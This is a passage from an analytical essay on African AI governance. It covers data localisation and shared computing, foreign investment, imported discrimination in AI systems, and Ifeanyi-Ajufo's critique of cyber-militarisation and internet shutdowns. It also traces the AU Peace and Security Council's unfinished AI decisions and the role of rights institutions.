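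But sharing requires a good deal of trust, because a government would have to place its records under the jurisdiction of another country's courts, and both countries would need compatible rules on who may see them. Sharing could also replace dependence on America or China with dependence on South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. That may be an improvement, since those countries belong to the AU and are subject to whatever rules its members agree on, but a small state would still have little influence over the owner of the machines. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's preference for a harmonised African approach to data protection fits shared computing better than it fits 55 separate localisation regimes, although she did not propose sharing in the interview.

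### The case for foreign investment

Africa's data centres meet only a fraction of demand, and its governments and companies seem unlikely to pay for enough new ones soon. Bômont and Marangio find that local cloud and AI computing capacity is still limited even in Ghana and Kenya, two of the most active countries in digital policy. Foreign investors can bring money and expertise now, and even a centre built for profit may give African hospitals and start-ups somewhere nearby to run their software.

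China, the United States, South Korea and India all want a share of African digital markets, and the European Union presents itself as a way to diversify. This competition may give African governments only limited bargaining power, because the main powers dominate different layers of the technology. According to Bômont and Marangio, three Chinese brands had 38 per cent of Africa's mobile phone market in 2024, and China is a major supplier of network equipment. American companies dominate cloud services and software, and Android, Windows and iOS together had 94 per cent of the market for operating systems. A country that buys its network from China and its software from the United States may therefore have few alternatives for either. Telecommunications services are more mixed, and the largest operator, MTN, is South African.

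Europe's offer to Kenya shows what dependence on better terms might look like. In March 2026 Kenya became the first African country to open a formal digital dialogue with the EU. The two sides discussed connecting Kenyan firms and researchers to European "AI factories", which provide computing for AI. Kenyans would gain access to powerful machines without buying them, but Europe would keep control of them. Bômont and Marangio work for the EU's security research institute, so one would expect them to see merit in European partnerships. But they also say that projects must be affordable and local people must be able to maintain them.

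Ifeanyi-Ajufo does not oppose foreign investment. In the interview she pointed out that Western powers, like China, use digital aid to pursue their interests, and that Chinese products are popular because people can afford them. She thought states had the right to choose their partners, and that acceptance would depend partly on whether local people or foreign experts led the work. Her argument is therefore about the terms of investment. A government could write some of these into a contract, such as the use of local staff, a right to audit the system, and the ability to move data to another supplier.

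### What the AI Strategy says about data

The Strategy raises many of her concerns about outside control but takes no clear position on data localisation. It recommends that governments write data strategies that "address issues of localisation, data classification and cross-border data transfers", without specifying which data should stay in the country. For common principles, it refers governments to the AU Data Policy Framework. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's suggestion that electoral and other sensitive government data be localised first would fill part of the gap.

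The Strategy is more definite about sharing data within Africa. It proposes regional data pools, for example on climate change, and a regional instrument to govern data transfers for AI. The instrument would follow the Framework and the Malabo Convention, which most AU members had not ratified. National laws are another obstacle. According to Leeds Beckett University's summary, Odubela's dissertation also finds that African countries increasingly allow transfers if the recipient protects the data adequately. But their laws and institutions differ, and many have borrowed from European rules that do not suit the AU's plans for integration.

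The Strategy also calls for governments to open more public data to researchers and companies. This would help African developers, who often cannot get the data they need, but also foreign developers, who have more computing power to exploit it. The Strategy raises the concern that AI systems will appropriate indigenous knowledge, but it sets no general terms for sharing the proceeds when outsiders use African datasets. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's question about who benefits therefore remains open. One answer would be a licence that charges large foreign companies and lets local researchers use the data free, though it might be hard to enforce.

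Older ideas of digital sovereignty are in some tension with what AI requires. Gagliardone (2024), in *Lock-out, lock-in, and networked sovereignty*, associates digital sovereignty, especially in the internet's early years, with efforts to keep certain information out of a country. AI sovereignty, by contrast, is a state's ability to obtain and use the data produced inside it. By that standard, records that sit unused on a secure government server contribute nothing to AI sovereignty. The Strategy's emphasis on datasets, skills and computing is closer to Gagliardone's account of AI sovereignty than a simple storage rule would be.

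### Imported discrimination

Dependence on foreign technology raises an ethical problem even if the data never leave the country. In *Technology Dependence & Racial Inequality*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo (2023) links racial discrimination to reliance on technologies from places that give little thought to including all races in their design. She says this dependence "perhaps" makes racial inequality worse. The paper, published by Harvard's Carr Center, concerns digital technology generally, but the argument also applies to AI. A face-recognition system trained mainly on white faces may work less well in Lagos, and a Nigerian bank that buys it may be unable to correct it.

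Her remedy is "human rights by design", in which companies would apply standards such as equality and non-discrimination while designing a product, and build in safeguards against racial discrimination before anyone uses it. For an AI company selling in Africa, this would presumably mean testing the system on the people it will be used on, involving some of them in the design, and not releasing the product if it fails them. Waiting for complaints would not be enough, particularly where customers have few alternatives.

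The legal basis for requiring this is weaker than the moral case. Achiume (2020), in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, examined the same problem for the UN Human Rights Council. The Promise Institute's *Racial Discrimination and Emerging Digital Technologies* (2022) summarises that report as setting out states' obligations and companies' responsibility. Ifeanyi-Ajufo, however, writes of an obligation on companies. In practice, a government would usually have to create such an obligation through national law or its contracts, and a small country may have trouble imposing it on a company that could leave.

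Local design does not guarantee fairness. A system that a Kenyan developer trains on data from Nairobi may work badly for rural people, and a national system can disadvantage an ethnic minority as easily as an imported one. According to the AI Strategy, bias can come from the society where a system is used, as well as from foreign data and unrepresentative development teams. Local developers may notice problems sooner, but their systems still need to be tested for bias.

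The Strategy's ethical provisions partly achieve human rights by design. They prohibit discrimination on grounds including race, ethnic origin, sex and language, and call for assessments before and after a system is introduced to find harm to women and other groups. Governments would publish registers of the AI systems in use, with details of incidents and how to complain. The Strategy also appeals to African values such as Ubuntu, which it describes as respecting the community over the individual, but it does not explain how to resolve conflicts between a community's interest in using data and a person's privacy.

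The proposed safeguards do not fully cover imported systems. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to develop large new AI systems, but this review may not cover finished products that foreign companies sell in Africa. The Strategy's list of requests to the private sector does not include human rights safeguards. Its provision for public procurement standards is more promising. Before buying a system, a ministry can demand test results for its country's population and refuse to pay without them, even if the country has no AI law and the company designed the system abroad.

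## AI, state security and human rights

Testing an AI system before buying it can protect people from a faulty product, but it does not stop a government from using a working system against them. Ifeanyi-Ajufo warns that many African governments treat cyberspace mainly as a matter of national security, an approach she calls cyber-militarisation. Her warning was about cybersecurity, but it is also relevant to AI because the AU has been treating AI as a security matter too since 2024.

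### Shutdowns and foreign models

In her 2023 interview with the Global Economic Governance Programme, Ifeanyi-Ajufo said that cyber-militarisation had contributed to "cyber-authoritarianism". In a crisis, governments shut down the internet or block a service, as Nigeria did with Twitter from 2021 to 2022, instead of dealing with the weaknesses that leave citizens exposed online. A civilian government imposed the Twitter ban, so "militarisation" here describes a way of thinking about threats that need not involve soldiers.

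Ifeanyi-Ajufo linked this approach to Russia and China, citing mostly diplomatic evidence. Few African states had ratified the Budapest Convention, but many supported the Russian resolution that began the talks on a UN cybercrime treaty. In those talks, Russia spoke for some African countries, including Burkina Faso, and African delegations tended to favour Russian and Chinese positions on the draft's human rights article. She also criticised the AU for its silence about authoritarian practices.

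This is better evidence of shared interests than of Russian or Chinese influence. A president facing protests has his own reasons to cut off the internet, and African delegations had their own reasons to support the UN treaty. Ifeanyi-Ajufo partly allowed for this by saying the African approach has its own features. The diplomatic pattern has also become less clear since 2023, as more African countries have joined the Budapest Convention.

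Her alternative is the people-centred approach that she praised in the AU's Digital Transformation Strategy, with a role for business and civil society. She pointed to the African Internet Governance Forum and its regional versions, where organisations such as Paradigm Initiative work with governments on digital rights and cybersecurity. These forums can only advise governments against internet shutdowns, and she acknowledged that even regional rules have not prevented them in ECOWAS countries.

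### Her briefing to the UN Security Council

Ifeanyi-Ajufo raised these concerns at the UN Security Council's second formal meeting on cyberspace, in New York on 20 June 2024. According to the verbatim record of the *9662nd meeting* (2024), she asked members to consider cyber threats in light of regional conditions. She said that many developing states, especially in Africa, lack the skills and infrastructure to reach the standards others expect, and that these gaps differ from region to region.

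Her examples of damaging cyberattacks showed that governments that have suffered them have good reason to think about national security. In July 2023 attackers disabled Kenya's eCitizen platform, cutting off access to more than 5,000 government services, and a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. Malawi stopped issuing passports after an attack on its immigration service's computers. She also cited the Kenyan regulator's count of 860 million cyberattacks in 2023, though a number that large presumably includes many automated attempts that failed.

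But she told the Security Council that states also violate human rights "under the pretext of cybersecurity" by shutting down internet access, especially during armed conflicts. Shutdowns deprive people of information and have prevented humanitarian workers from doing their jobs. She did not name any of the governments responsible.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo mentioned AI only twice. She said its use was worsening the disinformation that threatens peace in parts of Africa, and she listed it among the disruptive technologies that make societies more vulnerable. She did not discuss autonomous weapons or government use of AI.

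Ifeanyi-Ajufo's requests to the Security Council mostly concerned capacity and cooperation. She asked for regional cyberattack response teams, 24-hour contact points and regional cybersecurity centres. She suggested a UN working group on peace and security in cyberspace, and clearer guidelines on what counts as an armed attack there and when a state may defend itself. She also asked the Council to encourage each region to develop its own framework, and later led the drafting of Africa's. None of these requests dealt directly with shutdowns, although she ended by calling for standards to hold governments accountable.

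Ifeanyi-Ajufo complains that governments see cyberspace as a security issue, which is in some tension with asking the UN Security Council to take it on. The United Nations' *Digital Breakthroughs Must Serve Betterment of People, Planet, Speakers Tell Security Council* summarises the debate that followed, in which African states disagreed about the Council's role. Gambia, Sierra Leone and Mozambique favoured one. Egypt objected that a body with so few members should not set rules for everyone. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's request makes sense if international rules would restrain governments, but the Council's involvement could also give them a new security argument for controlling the internet.

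Ifeanyi-Ajufo reported one African success, the Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace, which the AU's Peace and Security Council (PSC) adopted on 29 January 2024. She said Africa was the first region to agree on such a position, and that no earlier position document on the subject had a section on capacity-building. In the same briefing, she said states seemed insufficiently aware of their duties not to intervene in each other's affairs, to prevent harm from their territory and to settle disputes peacefully. But states owe these duties mainly to one another, so the duties offer little help to a citizen whose own government has cut off the internet.

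Although Ifeanyi-Ajufo objects to cyber-militarisation, she accepts that AI can threaten national security. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Espionage*, Ifeanyi-Ajufo and Wan Rosli (2024) describe cyber espionage as a growing national security issue and examine how AI is expanding it. They argue that such spying affects relations between states, may change the nature of war, and raises the legal problem of how to classify spies who do not work for a state. They call for better policy and more capacity to deal with it.

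### The PSC's decisions on AI

The AU Peace and Security Council (PSC) held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, a week before Ifeanyi-Ajufo's briefing. The PSC's *Communiqué* (2024) makes many requests of the AU Commission and others. Ministers added more on 20 March 2025, according to Amani Africa's *March monthly Digest 2025* (2025). They met again on 16 April 2026, and the PSC's *Communiqué* (2026) shows that little had been finished.

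| What the PSC requested | First request | Status in the April 2026 communiqué |
|---|---|---|
| An advisory group on AI | June 2024 | At work |
| A study of AI's effects on peace, security and democracy | June 2024 | Unfinished |
| A common African position on AI | June 2024 | Unfinished |
| A common position on humanitarian law and AI in armed conflict | June 2024 | No mention |
| Frameworks for the military use of AI | June 2024 | Support for "meaningful human control", but no finished framework |
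| An African Charter on AI | March 2025 | A general call for "frameworks/charter" |
| An African fund for AI | March 2025 | Commission to speed up |
| A centre to monitor AI | March 2025 | No centre, but the Commission and advisory group are to monitor AI |

In April 2026 the PSC also asked member states to carry out the AI Strategy faster and told the Commission to explore an African centre of excellence on AI. The PSC called for industrial policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. This position favours localisation more than the AI Strategy does, and more than Ifeanyi-Ajufo did in 2023.

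The AU still had no common position on AI 22 months after its Peace and Security Council (PSC) first asked for one. The position on cyberspace took only about 14 months from the PSC's first discussion in November 2022. Much of the delay came at the start, since AU experts were only beginning work on the AI position in November 2025. The subject is also broader, covering democracy and development as well as security, and it has kept growing. In its *Communiqué* (2026) of 9 March, the PSC asked for the position to include issues relating to women. Two PSC communiqués from August 2026, on human rights and early warning, do not mention a finished position.

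### The AI advisory group

The AI advisory group is supposed to help the Commission with much of this work. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group's mandate is to assess how AI affects peace, security and governance, and to advise on early warning, democratic processes, misinformation and the ethical use of AI by armed forces. The group has a renewable four-year term and must report every six months. The PSC's secretariat also serves as the group's secretariat.

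TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* reports that the group has nine members. Itodo, who now chairs it, is executive director of Yiaga Africa and helped lead a successful campaign in Nigeria to lower the minimum age for elected office. According to Amani Africa, the group's first meeting, on 6 March 2025, brought together experts from Africa's five regions, officials from two AU departments and the UN's technology office, and a representative of a network of think tanks.

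Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, including the common position. Ifeanyi-Ajufo advises the group, but its policy brief and the draft position are AU texts and can't be taken as her own views.

It is hard to tell whether the group has met its reporting duty. Amani Africa noted that the PSC did not refer to the six-monthly reports in March 2025, and in April 2026 the PSC asked only for "periodic reports". The vaguer wording may just be loose drafting, but a missed report is easier to notice when there is a fixed deadline.

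### The case for using AI

Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, chair of the AU Commission, gave the PSC a fuller case for AI in March 2025. He said in *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Peace, Security and Governance in Africa* (Youssouf, 2025) that early-warning systems can analyse social media, satellite images and economic data to detect rising tensions before violence begins. Mediators can use AI to map what each side in a conflict wants. It can also help counter terrorism by tracking people's movements, finding suspicious payments and looking for signs of radicalisation online. It can detect fraud in elections and analyse voting patterns.

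Youssouf named no African system that had achieved these things, but Amani Africa gives examples. Mali has worked with an international partnership that uses AI to predict conflicts over scarce water, and South Africa has used a system that detects gunfire. The threats are also real. An Islamic State affiliate in West Africa has deployed armed drones, and aircraft over eastern Congo have had their satellite navigation jammed.

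The case for using AI seems stronger for forecasting where conflict will occur than for identifying dangerous individuals. If a system wrongly predicts a water conflict, a government may send mediators to a district that does not need them. Identifying terrorists is harder because they are rare. Suppose one social media user in 10,000 is a recruit and a system classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. Among a million users, it would find 99 of the 100 recruits but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Any search for a few people among millions has this problem. Youssouf acknowledged that unregulated AI can violate privacy and produce biased decisions, but he did not say what should happen to people who are wrongly flagged.

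Ifeanyi-Ajufo's concern suggests that a government could also misuse a correct warning. Software that detects rising anger on social media can help officials send mediators, but it can also help them arrest protest organisers or time an internet shutdown. APAnews' *Morocco advocates AI for peace and security* reports that Morocco's foreign minister has proposed African systems for detecting hate speech and responding rapidly to information manipulation. Such systems could save lives where incitement leads to killing, but someone must decide what counts as hate speech or manipulation, and a government in a tight election is poorly suited to do so.

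### From optimism to realism

Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, argue that the PSC took a techno-optimist view in June 2024 and began to take a more realistic one in April 2026, citing its new emphasis on African control of the technology and on meaningful human control, the principle that people rather than machines should make the critical decisions about using force. They still want the PSC to pay more attention to autonomous weapons and drones, which have become preferred weapons in several African conflicts, and to AI's effects on jobs, energy and water. They also want a fuller human rights framework to address biometric surveillance, misuse of face recognition and "digital authoritarian tools".

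The shift looks smaller when one compares the two communiqués. The PSC was already asking for rules on military AI in 2024, and in 2026 it still wanted AI tools in its early-warning system. Its position on human rights arguably weakened. In the 2024 communiqué, the PSC twice called for AI to comply with human rights law or norms, whereas in April 2026 it referred to international law and international humanitarian law but did not mention human rights by name. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, so it does not restrain a government that uses face recognition on a peaceful demonstration.

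The PSC became more realistic mainly about foreign powers and companies, stressing sovereignty and the danger of digital exploitation. Ifeanyi-Ajufo shares those worries, but cyber-militarisation is about what African governments do to their own citizens, which the PSC has been slower to discuss. In March 2025 it stressed the misuse of AI by non-state actors, as did Youssouf. A year later, in its communiqué on women, it asked the Commission to track the risks to women from the use of AI by "both state and non-state actors". This was a useful step, although it covered only women.

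### Citizens and rights institutions

Civil society has a representative on the advisory group, whose chair comes from an organisation that works on democracy and elections. In March 2025 the PSC said that civil society, researchers and citizens should help ensure that AI meets African needs. But the group advises the AU Commission, and the common position goes to the PSC, which is made up of governments. Citizens cannot block a proposal at either stage.

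The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the AU's main human rights monitor, has also played a small part. Neither the AU's description of the advisory group nor Amani Africa's account of its first meeting names the commission as a participant. The commission was already studying AI and human rights in March 2025, but the PSC did not acknowledge the study when it called for an African regulatory framework.

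The AU Peace and Security Council (PSC) gave the rights commission more attention on 21 August 2026. According to the *Communiqué of the 1362nd meeting of the PSC* (2026), the two bodies are to appoint contact officers and share information routinely. The PSC also asked for human rights indicators in the AU's early-warning system, and told the AU Commission to help states use AI while ensuring that nobody uses it to violate human rights.

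But at the same meeting the PSC asked for tighter control of the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with observer status at the rights commission. Nearly 600 have this status, though some no longer exist, so a review is reasonable. The PSC also wants the rights commission to withdraw the status of any NGO that violates AU principles, and says NGOs must comply strictly with national law. In a country that bans online criticism of the government, that requirement could silence the organisations best placed to report a shutdown or unlawful surveillance.

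Three days later, the AU Peace and Security Council (PSC) approved a prototype tool for mapping threats across the continent. The AU's counter-terrorism centre, its police cooperation body and a committee of African intelligence services will develop it with the African Peer Review Mechanism, which assesses how well states are governed. The PSC's *Communiqué of the 1364th meeting of the PSC* (2026) lists organised crime, terrorist financing and governance among the subjects that early warning must cover, but not human rights. The communiqué does not mention AI, but the PSC wants both AI and this tool in the same early-warning system. The working group in charge of the tool may add other AU bodies, so the rights commission could still join. If it does not, security agencies will have much more say than rights institutions over what the system treats as a threat.
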